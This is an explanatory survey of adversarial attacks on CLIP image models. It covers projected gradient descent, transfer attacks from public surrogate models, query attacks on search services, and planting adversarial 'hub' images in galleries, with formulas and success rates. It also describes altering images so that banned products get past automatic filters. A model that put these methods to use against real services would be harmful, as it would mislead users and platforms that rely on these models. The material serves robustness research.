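# Attacks on CLIP-based image search and zero-shot classification with limited access to the model and its training data

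## How CLIP models label and find images, and how a small change misleads them

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a method for training two neural networks together, one for images and one for texts, so that they turn a picture and a sentence describing it into similar lists of numbers. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in January 2021 and let anyone download their parameters. Because the method makes any image comparable with any text, the same model can label photographs, search a photo library from a typed phrase, or find pictures that resemble a given one. Many image services use CLIP or related models. Changing an image's pixels by amounts too small to notice can change the label such a service gives it or the searches in which it appears. An attacker can sometimes do this without ever having seen the service's model or its training data.

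### Two encoders and one score

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector, called its embedding. A CLIP model is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for texts, whose embeddings have the same number of dimensions and so lie in the same space. The model scores how well an image and a text match by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. This is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

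Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original models on 400 million images paired with text from the web. At each step the encoders process a batch of N pairs, and the training program fills an N×N table with the similarity of every image to every text. The true pairs lie on the diagonal. Training raises those entries and lowers all the others, which is why the method has "contrastive" in its name. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, give a compact form of the quantity that training minimises:

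$$
-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]
$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the embeddings of image *i* and text *i*, scaled to length 1 so that their dot product equals their cosine similarity. The left-hand fraction compares image *i* with every text in the batch, and the right-hand fraction compares text *i* with every image. Each fraction approaches 1, and its logarithm approaches 0, as the similarity of the true pair rises further above that of the other pairs.

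The number $t$ is a scale factor that the model learns along with its other parameters. Papers often give its inverse, the temperature, which starts at 0.07 and settles at 0.01, according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026). So $t$ rises from about 14 to 100, the maximum that Radford and colleagues set.

Later models keep the two encoders but change the training. SigLIP, which Zhai and colleagues proposed, treats every image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question and adds a learned constant to the scaled similarity. The constant does not change which text scores highest. SigLIP 2 and Jina-CLIP-v2, two multilingual successors tested in the retrieval benchmark *MultiHaystack* (2026), also use two encoders. All of these models count as CLIP models here because an attacker who can move an image's embedding can change its score in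 any of them.

### From the score to a label or a search result

To classify an image, the operator of a service writes each candidate label as a short text, typically "A photo of a dog." or the like, and embeds it. The image gets the label whose text embedding is most similar to its own. This is zero-shot classification: the model needs no training on those particular labels, and the operator can change the list at any time. A softmax turns the scores $s_c$ into probabilities:

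$$
p_c=\frac{e^{t s_c}}{\sum_{k}e^{t s_k}}
$$

*BiCLIP* (2026) notes that SigLIP's users typically apply the same softmax at this stage, even though its training did without one.

Retrieval uses the same similarity as classification, but compares one query with many images rather than one image with many labels. The service embeds its gallery, the collection of images it searches, and stores the vectors. When someone types a phrase, the text encoder embeds it and the service returns the gallery images whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the phrase's vector. If the query is a picture, the image encoder embeds it instead.

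Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 0.31 with "A photo of a dog." and 0.27 with "A photo of a wolf.", and these are the only two labels. Multiplying by a scale of 100 turns the scores into 31 and 27. Since $e^4$ is about 55, the odds are 55 to 1 for dog, and the softmax gives about 98% for dog and 2% for wolf. Now suppose a change to the pixels lowers the dog score by 0.02, to 0.29, and raises the wolf score by 0.03, to 0.30. The softmax then gives about 73% for wolf, so the model picks the wrong label.

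The scale $t$ turned a difference of 0.04 between the original scores into a probability of 98%. With $t=1$, the same scores would have given 51% and 49%, but the label would have been the same because it depends only on which score is larger.

Scores of this size are normal. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Modest-Align*, ran CLIP on the image-caption pairs in COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and found an average similarity of about 0.305. By their counts, about 87% of the pairs scored between 0.25 and 0.35. Even a well-matched image and text are therefore about 72 degrees apart, and most of the difference between good and mediocre matches falls within a range of 0.1. The training loss may contribute to this, because its gradient on a true pair's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the pair's softmax share. Once a lead of a few hundredths gives the true pair a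 98% share against a rival, training does little to widen that lead.

The image's embedding does not have to move far either. The gap between the two scores changes only when the embedding moves along the line joining the two text embeddings. If the dog and wolf texts have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, turning the image's embedding about 4.5 degrees in the right direction is enough to move the dog and wolf scores from 0.31 and 0.27 to 0.29 and 0.30.

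In retrieval, an altered gallery image competes with other images instead of other labels. To appear among the first ten results for "dog", it needs a higher similarity to that text than the image currently in tenth place. The similarity needed is higher in a gallery with thousands of clear dog photographs than in one with three.

### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is a pattern $\delta$ that someone computes and adds to an image $x$ in order to change a model's output, while the image still looks the same to a person. The usual way to enforce "looks the same" is a perturbation budget, ε, the most by which any single pixel value may change:

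$$
\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon
$$

Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 1/255 allows each value to change by at most one level, and 16/255 allows sixteen levels, or about 6% of the range. Researchers set a budget by convention so that experiments can be compared. Some attacks don't use one, such as those that paste a conspicuous patch onto part of the picture.

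A change of one level in 255 can matter because an image contains so many colour values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of most of the original CLIP models, has 150,528. Shifting the gap between two labels by 0.05, as in the dog example, requires an average contribution of only about one three-millionth from each value. Random noise shifts the gap far less because its contributions mostly cancel. A perturbation succeeds when nearly all of its tiny changes shift the gap in the same direction, so the attacker's main problem is finding which way to change each value.

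The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's access to the victim model, the model behind the service under attack. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms "white-box" and "black-box". In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the victim model completely, including its architecture and parameters. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks that knowledge and must work from the service's answers or from another model. Real cases fall at many points between these two settings.

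### Projected gradient descent

With the parameters in hand, an attacker can calculate the right direction. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the yardstick for robustness. It needs a loss $L$ that grows as the attack gets closer to its goal. For an untargeted attack, which aims at any wrong label, $L$ is usually $-\log p$ of the correct label. For a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen label, $L$ can be $\log p$ of that label. The procedure is then:

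1. Start from the original image plus a little random noise.
2. Run the image through the model, compute $L$, and work backwards through the network to find how $L$ would respond to a small increase in each pixel value. These responses make up the gradient.
3. Move every pixel value by the same small step, α, up or down, whichever raises $L$.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
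5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\Pi_\varepsilon$ for the projection, each round computes

$$
x^{(i+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\!\left[x^{(i)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla L(x^{(i)})\right)\right]
$$

Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget limits each pixel separately. Changing a pixel with a weak influence doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attacker can change it by the same amount.

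PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible perturbation. To test how much it misses, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their images were handwritten digits and tiny photographs, which are very different from the images CLIP handles, but the method applies directly to CLIP.

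A small adversarial change to each image can remove most of an undefended CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, ran 20 rounds of untargeted PGD with a budget of 1/255, and average accuracy across 15 image collections fell from 64.90% to 7.21%. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, used 10 rounds and 16 collections, and accuracy fell from 61.51% to 2.70% at 1/255 and to 0.09% at 4/255. When they instead added random noise of up to 4/255 to the original images, accuracy was almost unchanged at 61.61%.

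The exact figures deserve some caution. Both teams tested on STL10, a set of animal and vehicle images, and had nearly equal accuracy on unaltered images (97.17% and 96.40%). Under attack at 1/255, accuracy fell to 38.50% for Dong and colleagues but to 11.0% for Xing and colleagues, whose attack ran half as many rounds. Implementation details evidently matter a good deal at this size of change. Both experiments also gave the attacker the victim model's parameters and the correct label of every image, so they measure the attack under the conditions most favourable to the attacker.

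PGD does not need labels at all. Huang and colleagues state two goals directly in terms of embeddings. The untargeted goal is to make the altered image's embedding as dissimilar as possible from the original's:

$$
\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)
$$

where $f$ is the image encoder. The targeted goal is to make the altered image's embedding as similar as possible to the embedding of a text that the attacker chose. Neither requires a guess about which labels a service uses, which makes these goals suitable for search engines as well as classifiers.

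### Four kinds of service

What counts as success depends on what the service does with the embedding.

| Service | Goes in | Comes out | What an altered image can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding API | An image or a text | Its embedding | An embedding close to one the attacker chose, or far from the original |
| Labelling API | An image | One or more labels, sometimes with scores | A wrong label in first place |
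| Text-to-image search | A typed phrase | Ranked gallery images | A place in results where the image does not belong, or absence from those where it does |
| Search by image | An image | Ranked gallery images | Unrelated results if the query is altered; a false match if a gallery item is |

An embedding API (an interface through which a customer's program sends inputs and gets vectors back) leaves the customer to compare the vectors. Each vector contains hundreds of numbers, so even a slight shift in the embedding is visible. A labelling API may hide the same shift. If the dog photograph's scores move from 0.31 and 0.27 to 0.30 and 0.28, a service that reports probabilities shows "dog" dropping from 98% to 88%, while a service that returns only the top label still returns "dog".

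In text-to-image search, users type their queries, so an attacker has to get an altered image into the gallery. This is easy on a marketplace where sellers upload their own photographs and perhaps impossible in a closed archive. The image also has to mislead the model on search phrases that the attacker may not know in advance.

In search by image, an attacker can target the query or the gallery. The search compares images with each other, but the contrastive loss described above only compares images with texts. *Cross the Gap* (2025) calls the resulting weakness intra-modal misalignment, meaning that the similarity between two images is a less reliable guide than the similarity between an image and a text. Retraining with a temperature of 1 instead of 0.01 reduced the misalignment, but higher temperatures also made the models worse at their other tasks.

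## What the attacker is assumed to see, send and know

"Black-box" means only that the attacker does not have the victim model's parameters. Published black-box attacks differ in whether the attacker can try images on the service first, how much the answers reveal, which models and images the attacker already has, and whether the attacker can add anything to the gallery. Two "black-box" success rates may therefore come from attackers with very different resources.

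### Queries, answers, data and ready-made models

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker has to work with. (The title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security.)

Suya and colleagues first divide attacks by whether the attacker can query the victim model before sending the final altered image. Without queries, an attacker usually relies on a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on surrogates (substitute models the attacker has full access to) in the hope that it also works on the victim. An attacker who can query may instead run a query attack, which improves the image step by step using the service's answers. A hybrid attack is a query attack that starts from, or is guided by, the result of a transfer attack. Queries often cost money, and services may cap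 them or notice an unusual number. However, Suya and colleagues give one example of unlimited querying, in which the model runs on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave that hides its parameters.

The taxonomy then divides attackers with query access by how detailed the answers they receive are. A service may return only its top label, the scores of a few top labels, or the scores of all labels.

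Two more dimensions, quality and quantity, describe the attacker's data. Quality is how much the data overlaps with the victim's training data, in images or labels, and the overlap can be absent, partial or complete. Suya and colleagues compare distributions rather than individual files, so new photographs from the same source count as complete overlap. Quantity is whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

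Many attackers collect no data and download a pretrained model instead. Suya and colleagues class them as having no data, but rate the quality of their data by the data the downloaded model was trained on. They reason that an attacker whose model was trained on images like the victim's benefits from the overlap without having seen those images. This rule matters a great deal for CLIP because some open-weight CLIP models were trained on billions of image-text pairs.

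An attacker can also use some of these resources to obtain others. Enough data makes it possible to train a surrogate, and enough queries make it possible to train a copy of the victim model, although the number of queries may be prohibitive. DiSGUIDE, a method that Suya and colleagues cite, needs at least four million for models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs with only ten labels.

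The survey found that researchers had studied some combinations heavily and others hardly at all. Only one attack was designed for services that return the scores of a few top labels, as commercial labelling services commonly do. No attack assumed plentiful data with only partial overlap, although Suya and colleagues thought this was perhaps the most realistic case.

They also adapted Square Attack, a random search that normally uses all the scores, to a service that returns only the top label and its score, to test whether existing methods could easily fill such a gap. In targeted tests with up to 100,000 queries, the adapted attack beat the previous best method for that setting but mostly lost to an attack that ignores the score. Extra information cannot hurt an attacker, who can ignore it, but a method that uses it badly can do worse than one that works without it.

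### What a CLIP service's answers reveal

Suya and colleagues had classifiers with fixed labels in mind. CLIP services can give both richer and stranger answers.

The most informative output an attacker can see is an embedding. If the attacker can also embed text, they can use an image's embedding to compute its score against any label, whereas a complete list of scores covers only the labels chosen by the service's operator.

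Scores usually reach the customer as probabilities. Under the softmax that zero-shot classification uses, the probabilities of two labels $a$ and $b$ satisfy

$$
\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}=t\,(s_a-s_b)
$$

so they reveal the gap between any two similarities, though not the similarities themselves. The gap is what an attacker on a classifier needs. Rounding can hide it, however. With two labels and a scale $t$ of 100, narrowing the gap from 0.10 to 0.08 lowers the top probability from 99.995% to 99.97%, and a service that reports whole percentages shows 100% both times. Such a service tells the attacker no more than a bare label would until the lead has become small.

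When a service returns only a label, the attacker can't see changes in the model's scores that are too small to change that label, so attacks tend to start from an image that already has the desired label. To get a dog photograph labelled "wolf", for example, the attacker can take a picture that the service already labels "wolf" and make it more like the dog photograph for as long as the label stays the same.

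Search by image returns a ranked list, often without labels or scores. *QAIR* (2021) describes an attack that needs only the first k results. It compares the results before and after each change to the query image, and rates a change higher the fewer images the two lists share. In a test on Microsoft's Bing Visual Search, it succeeded 98% of the time with an average of 33 queries. A ranked list without scores can therefore still guide an attacker, at least one who only wants to remove the correct results and doesn't care what replaces them.

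### Labels, search phrases and the gallery

The taxonomy says little about three kinds of knowledge or permission that matter for CLIP services.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows every label the victim model can give. Its attack, UnivIntruder, pushes images towards one label and away from the rest. When the attack didn't use the other labels, its success rate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, fell by about 50 to 60 percentage points.

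Keeping the exact wording of the labels secret evidently gives an operator little protection. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker reworded labels, such as "Jet-powered aircraft" for "Airplane", and in another trial they padded the list with 1,000 irrelevant entries. Success never fell by more than five points. The attacker still had a fair description of every category in both trials, so neither tested an attacker who has no idea what the categories are. Attacks whose goals are stated in terms of embeddings, like those of Huang and colleagues, need no list of labels.

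In text-to-image search, the attacker may also know something about what people type. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) studies adversarial hubs, which are gallery items altered so that their embeddings lie close to those of many unrelated search queries. The paper distinguishes exact knowledge, a small sample of the real queries, from proxy knowledge, a sample from a related source such as a public set of captions. When the attacker had the victim model's parameters and 100 real queries, the altered image came first for 85.1% of 25,000 test queries. With captions from three other collections instead of the real queries, it came first for between 4.8% and 35.8%. An attack can therefore be much less effective without real queries, even when the attacker knows everything about the model.

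An attacker who targets the gallery must be allowed to add items to it, as sellers on a marketplace are. Some attacks also require the attacker to know what else the gallery contains, which is often less plausible.

### Four meanings of "no access to training data"

In its narrowest sense, limited access to training data means that the attacker does not have the victim's training images. This can restrict the attacker very little. According to Xu and colleagues, most research on transfer attacks uses surrogates trained on the same dataset as the victim model. An attacker who downloads such a surrogate does not need the images, because the surrogate has already learned from them. Suya and colleagues' rule counts this as complete overlap with the victim's training data.

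A stronger claim is that the attacker has no data from the same distribution. Xu and colleagues partly meet this condition. To attack ImageNet classifiers, they compute their perturbation on images from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, after removing every class that the classifiers were trained to recognise. But their surrogate is a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a very large set of captioned web images that almost certainly includes photographs of objects from those classes.

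Huang and colleagues found that their attack transferred about equally well whichever set of images they computed it on, and concluded that the surrogates matter most. If that holds generally, an attacker loses little by working without the victim's images, as long as the surrogate was trained on similar ones. Suya and colleagues point to evidence that removing all overlap with the victim's images can weaken attacks considerably.

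The phrase can also refer to the victim's classes, where it can mean either that the attacker has no pictures of the classes or that the attacker doesn't know which classes exist. Xu and colleagues' attacker knows the class names but has no pictures. Another attacker could copy all the photographs from a shop's website without knowing how the shop's software categorises them.

"No access" can also mean that the attacker cannot alter the training data. An attacker who can alter it could plant examples that teach the model a flaw, which is called data poisoning. Suya and colleagues leave poisoning out of their taxonomy, and Xu and colleagues attack models without interfering with their training. An attacker does not need to be able to read the data to alter it. For example, someone who publishes images that a web crawler later collects may alter a training set without seeing the rest of it.

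When an attacker plants an image in a gallery, the service stores one more vector, but the encoder's parameters don't change. This differs from data poisoning, although the hubness study calls a gallery that contains a hub "poisoned". The planted image becomes training data only if the operator later trains the model on the gallery.

### Who submits the image, and whom it harms

Whether a successful attack on search does any harm depends on which image the attacker alters and who uses it afterwards. An attacker who alters a picture and then searches with it worsens only their own results.

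Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, separate attacks on a gallery item, which they call the candidate, from attacks on the query picture. (They call the latter "Query Attack", but it need not involve any answers from the service, so it is not a query attack in the sense defined above.) To raise a candidate $c$ in the results for a set of queries $Q$, their attacker alters $c$ so as to reduce

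$$
L(c,Q;X)=\sum_{q\in Q}\ \sum_{x\in X}\big[d(q,c)-d(q,x)\big]_+
$$

$X$ is the gallery, $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Each term measures how much closer another gallery image $x$ is to the query than the candidate is. The sum is zero when no gallery image is closer to any of the queries than the candidate is. The attacker reduces the sum by projected gradient descent. If the attacker alters the query image instead, the formula is the same except that $q$ is the image that changes and the outer sum runs over the candidates the attacker wants to raise in the ranking.

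This method requires the attacker to know the rest of the gallery, since the sum runs over it. In their hubness study, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by moving the image towards the average embedding of the sample queries, which involves no other gallery items.

Zhou and colleagues imagine a malicious seller who raises their own product in the search results or lowers a competitor's. To raise their own product, the seller only needs to upload a photograph, as any seller can. Lowering a competitor's product is harder because this method requires altering the competitor's picture.

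Zhou and colleagues' example of an attacker who alters the query picture is a "man in the middle", such as a dishonest advertising company that intercepts a shopper's photograph on its way to the search engine. The shopper will notice that something is wrong if a photograph of a lamp brings up toasters, so they add to the formula a term that keeps the most relevant other results near the top while the chosen products move.

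Besides acting as a man in the middle, an attacker can post an altered picture online and wait for others to search with it, perhaps to check where it came from. The tests on commercial search engines leave this step out. *QAIR* altered the query picture in its test on Bing. Xu and colleagues submitted 100 altered images by hand to Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD, in tests published in October 2025. These experiments show that the search engines returned wrong results to whoever submitted the images, but not how many other people would submit them, which determines the harm.

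Labelling services are different because the person who submits an image is often not the one who relies on the label. A seller can alter and submit a photograph of a banned product so that it gets past an automatic filter, and the buyers and the marketplace then bear the consequences. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an accessibility tool that describes images aloud, where whoever posted the picture controls what listeners hear.

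A planted gallery item needs no cooperation from its victims. It competes in every search that anyone makes and pushes another result down whenever it appears in the results. But the attacker may find it harder to learn from the service's answers. The attacker has to upload each new version of the item and wait for the service to index it, whereas an altered query picture returns new results at once. The query attack in the hubness study avoids this delay by assuming that the attacker can query the embedding model directly.

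### Two hard cases

ImageBind is a model from Meta that embeds images, text, sound and three other kinds of input in a single space. In *ImageBind*, Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) took the image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, a family of open-weight CLIP models, and kept them frozen while training the encoders for the other inputs. They note that ImageBind's zero-shot results on images and videos therefore match OpenCLIP's. Researchers have attacked ImageBind with perturbations computed on OpenCLIP and still called the attacks black-box.

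Huang and colleagues call an attack white-box if the victim model is among the surrogates, and black-box otherwise. An attack on ImageBind through images is effectively white-box if the surrogate is the same OpenCLIP model that Girdhar and colleagues used, because both models turn the same image into the same embedding. Huang and colleagues' definition would still label it black-box, since ImageBind and OpenCLIP are nominally different models. An attack through sound is not effectively white-box, because OpenCLIP has no encoder for sound.

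The published figures suggest that this happened. In the hubness study, ImageBind found the right image among the first ten results for 81.0% of captions, and the OpenCLIP vision transformer that served as one of its surrogates did so for 81.1%. Their figures for the first result and the first five were just as close. In the illusions study, perturbations computed on an OpenCLIP vision transformer worked on ImageBind in 100% of cases and on OpenCLIP's ResNet-50, which has a different design, in none. A shared family name is evidently a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer.

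AudioCLIP, another model that handles sound, is an intermediate case because its makers started with a CLIP model and continued training it. Zhang and colleagues found that their illusions worked on a partly trained version of AudioCLIP but not on the finished one. Suya and colleagues' taxonomy has no separate category for models related in this way. It counts both a surrogate with the victim's exact parameters and one that only learned from the same data as complete overlap. With a commercial service, the attacker may not know how the surrogate is related to the service's model. An attacker who happens to download the model that the service runs carries out a white-box attack without knowing it.

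The other hard case is a service that returns raw embeddings but keeps its parameters secret. Access is limited in the sense that the attacker cannot compute the gradient. Projected gradient descent needs a new gradient at every step, and estimating one by changing one colour value at a time would take about 150,000 queries for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. But no other kind of response reveals as much, because the attacker can compute the exact distance from each query image to any target whose embedding they have. A top label alone would reveal far less. In results published in 2024, a hybrid attack by Zhang and colleagues used returned embeddings to attack Amazon's Titan embeddings and succeeded on 42% of test images. "Limited access" therefore describes such a service fairly only if it refers to the parameters.

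### Where the main attacks stand

The table sorts the main attacks by these assumptions. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that works when added to many different images.

| Attack | Answers used | What the attacker holds or knows | Image altered | Goal | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, main tests | None | Victim model, chosen queries, gallery | Gallery item or query picture | Raise or lower chosen items | Average rank, as a percentage of the gallery |
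| *QAIR* | Ranked list without labels | Query access only | Query picture | Replace the top results | Share of successful attempts |
| Huang and colleagues | None | 16 to 64 CLIP encoders, public images | Any image, universal perturbation | Any wrong output | Relative loss of accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues, illusions by transfer | None | Surrogates, chosen text | One image at a time | Match the chosen text | Chosen label comes first |
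| Zhang and colleagues, illusions by query or hybrid | Embeddings | Chosen text, other labels; surrogates for the hybrid | One image at a time | Match the chosen text | Chosen label comes first |
| Xu and colleagues | None | One CLIP model, all label names, unrelated images | Any image, universal perturbation | One chosen label | Share of images that get the label |
| Zhang and colleagues, hubs by transfer | None | Surrogates, sample queries, right to upload | Gallery item | Appear in many searches | Top-k rate |
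| Zhang and colleagues, hubs by query | Embeddings | Sample queries, right to upload | Gallery item | Appear in many searches | Top-k rate |

### Why the success rates are not comparable

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, so it depends on the goal. If an attacker wants a dog photograph labelled "hen" and the service labels it "wolf", the attempt fails as a targeted attack but would have succeeded as an untargeted one.

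The definition of a hit on the chosen target can be strict or loose. Xu and colleagues tested image search engines with "hen" as the target and sorted the results into four groups: hens, objects that resemble hens, things from a similar domain, and unrelated things. Their headline success rate of 84% for Baidu includes the first three groups. For hens alone, they state only that the rate exceeded 40% on all four search engines.

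Huang and colleagues measure something else under the same name. Their success rate is the proportion of the model's original performance that the perturbation destroys:

$$
\frac{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{adv}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}
$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's accuracy, or another score suited to the task, on the original images and $s_{\text{adv}}$ is the same score on the altered ones. A fall in accuracy from 60% to 24% therefore counts as 60% success. Unlike a share of attempts, this figure can be negative. One older attack in their comparison scored −0.9% on an image-captioning task because the captions got slightly better.

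The number of labels also limits this measure, because a model that guesses at random is still right some of the time. If an attack reduces a model with 90% accuracy on ten equally common labels to guessing, accuracy falls to 10% and the attack scores 89%. With 100 equally common labels and an original accuracy of 70%, the same attack would score 99%. Huang and colleagues' strongest perturbation scored 87.6% on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, and 97.8% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Much of this difference may come from the number of labels.

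In retrieval, the usual measure is the top-k rate, the share of queries for which the attacker's item appears among the first k results. The rate is calculated over queries, so a single altered picture can have a rate of 85%. It also depends heavily on k and on the size of the gallery. In one of the hubness study's tests of search by image, with a gallery of only 200 photographs, hubs came first for 4.1% of queries but appeared among the first ten for 90.7%.

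Zhou and colleagues report average ranks, which can make an attack look more useful than it is. In one test on handwritten digits, with a budget of about 26/255, they raised images from the middle of the ranking to an average position 12.7% of the way down. This is a large move, but in a gallery of 10,000 images the average position was still around 1,270th, where hardly any searcher would look. A follow-up, *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021), proposes a robustness score that combines several ranking attacks on the same model. The score helps compare models, but it does not make attacks with different goals comparable.

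Perturbation budgets also vary. Huang and colleagues allow changes of up to 12/255, and the two studies by Zhang and colleagues mostly use 16/255. Xu and colleagues use 32/255 by default, but used 16/255 on live services. On CIFAR-10, halving the budget to 16/255 reduced their attack's success rate from 96.3% to 71.1%.

Computing time can matter even more. Suya and colleagues criticise the custom of comparing transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, because a real attacker has no reason to stop there. In their targeted tests, one attack's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran longer, still in less time than a rival method needed for 40 steps.

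Unequal assumptions can also decide which of two attacks looks better. ODS-RGF, a query attack that uses four surrogates, was originally compared with Square Attack, which used none. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average, while Square Attack needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates by trying a transfer attack first and running Square Attack only on the images for which the transfer failed. The combined attack averaged 117 queries.

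## Attacks prepared on public models

Attackers compute transfer attacks on surrogate models without first querying the victim model. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%. Much of this variation depends on how closely the surrogates are related to the victim model, which is rarely clear from the headline figure.

### Why a perturbation can carry over

Projected gradient descent moves each colour value in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. The same move raises the victim's loss only where the two models' gradients have the same sign. If $g$ is the victim's gradient and $h$ is the surrogate's, a small perturbation $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(h)$ changes the victim's loss by about

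$$
\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i=\varepsilon\,(2p-1)\sum_i|g_i|
$$

where $p$ is the share of colour values on which the signs agree, with each value weighted by its influence on the victim. A white-box attacker has $p=1$. If the two gradients are unrelated, $p$ is about one half and the perturbation achieves almost nothing.

An attack can work even when agreement is only slightly better than chance. At $p=53\%$, the factor $2p-1$ is 0.06, so a perturbation with a budget of 16/255 has about the same effect as a white-box perturbation with a budget of 1/255, which removes most of an undefended CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy. The estimate is rough because gradients change as the image changes, but it shows why a larger budget can make up for lacking access to the victim model.

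An experiment by Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, suggests where the agreement between models comes from. They computed perturbations on a surrogate CLIP model from three starting images: a real photograph, random noise, and the average of all the images in the dataset. They then added each perturbation to the real photograph. All three worked on the surrogate. The perturbations made from noise or the average image lost much more of their effect than the one made from the photograph when tested on ALBEF and TCL, two models that process images and texts partly in shared layers. The gradients of these models also agreed less with the surrogate's. The loss was smaller on another CLIP model. A perturbation apparently combines changes that exploit the content of the photograph,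 to which many models respond, with changes that exploit peculiarities of the surrogate and closely related models.

Similar training data may also give models similar weaknesses. Huang and colleagues noticed that their universal perturbations looked like buildings mixed with scraps of lettering when the surrogates were trained on web images, and like aerial photographs when the surrogates were further trained on aerial photographs. But a pattern's effect on a model does not always match what people see in it. When the building-like pattern was added to photographs of places, one of OpenAI's CLIP models most often labelled them "cheese factory".

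An attack prepared on one model can work on another even if the two represent images differently internally. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares two kinds of attack on image classifiers. Changes to the pixels often carried over to other classifiers, while changes made directly to the numbers inside a network hardly did. The classifiers all take pixels in the same form, but each represents images internally in its own way. Attacks on CLIP models usually define their goal in terms of embeddings, but they change the pixels, so they are the kind that can transfer.

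### How a perturbation overfits its surrogate

Running the attack for longer keeps raising the surrogate's loss, but the later gains may depend on details specific to the surrogate. Differences in architecture make this overfitting worse.

Most CLIP image encoders use one of two designs. A convolutional network, such as a ResNet, slides small filters across the picture. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the picture into a fixed grid of squares and computes how they relate to each other. The number at the end of a name like ViT-B/16 is the width of each square in pixels.

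Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, took two overlapping crops of the same image and compared the gradients in the region they shared. With a ResNet-50, the gradients stayed consistent when the overlap was large. With vision transformers, their cosine similarity fell below 0.1 even when the crops shared most of their pixels, because these models divide the image into a grid of squares and a small shift puts different pixels into each square. An attacker who follows one such gradient is partly fitting the perturbation to the position of the grid.

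The gap between convolutional networks and transformers also appears with ordinary classifiers. In the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a basic attack computed on four convolutional networks succeeded at least 99% of the time on those four, but 32.2% of the time on a ViT. SVRE and Ghost, which are more elaborate methods, succeeded 31.5% and 18.2% of the time on the ViT. Success rates were higher on three other transformers, at 52.6% to 67.5%.

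Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on vision transformers could fool ResNets, but those computed on ResNets transferred poorly to vision transformers.

The usual remedies for poor transfer try to keep only the parts of a perturbation that work under varied conditions. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, combined four of them. Their attack computes gradients on randomly resized copies of the image, makes the perturbation less sensitive to small shifts, carries part of each gradient over to the next step, and uses several surrogates at once. They report that perturbations computed on CLIP models also worked on DINOv2, which was trained on images without any text. Attacks can therefore transfer between models trained in different ways, at least when the goal is only to move the embedding away from its original position.

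### Aiming at a chosen text

The targeted attack in the illusions study has a harder task, because the embedding must end up near a particular text. For a surrogate with image encoder $f_i$ and text encoder $g_i$, Zhang and colleagues minimise one minus the cosine similarity between the altered image and the chosen text $y$. With $K$ surrogates they minimise the average:

$$
\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[1-\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,g_i(y)\big)\Big]
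$$

Altering an image to match a wrong label works very well when the attacker has the model's parameters. In ImageBind, ordinary photographs have an average similarity of 0.29 to their correct labels. Images altered within a budget of 16/255 reached a similarity of 0.96 to wrong labels chosen at random.

To measure transfer, Zhang and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs and the same budget. An attempt succeeded if the chosen label came first.

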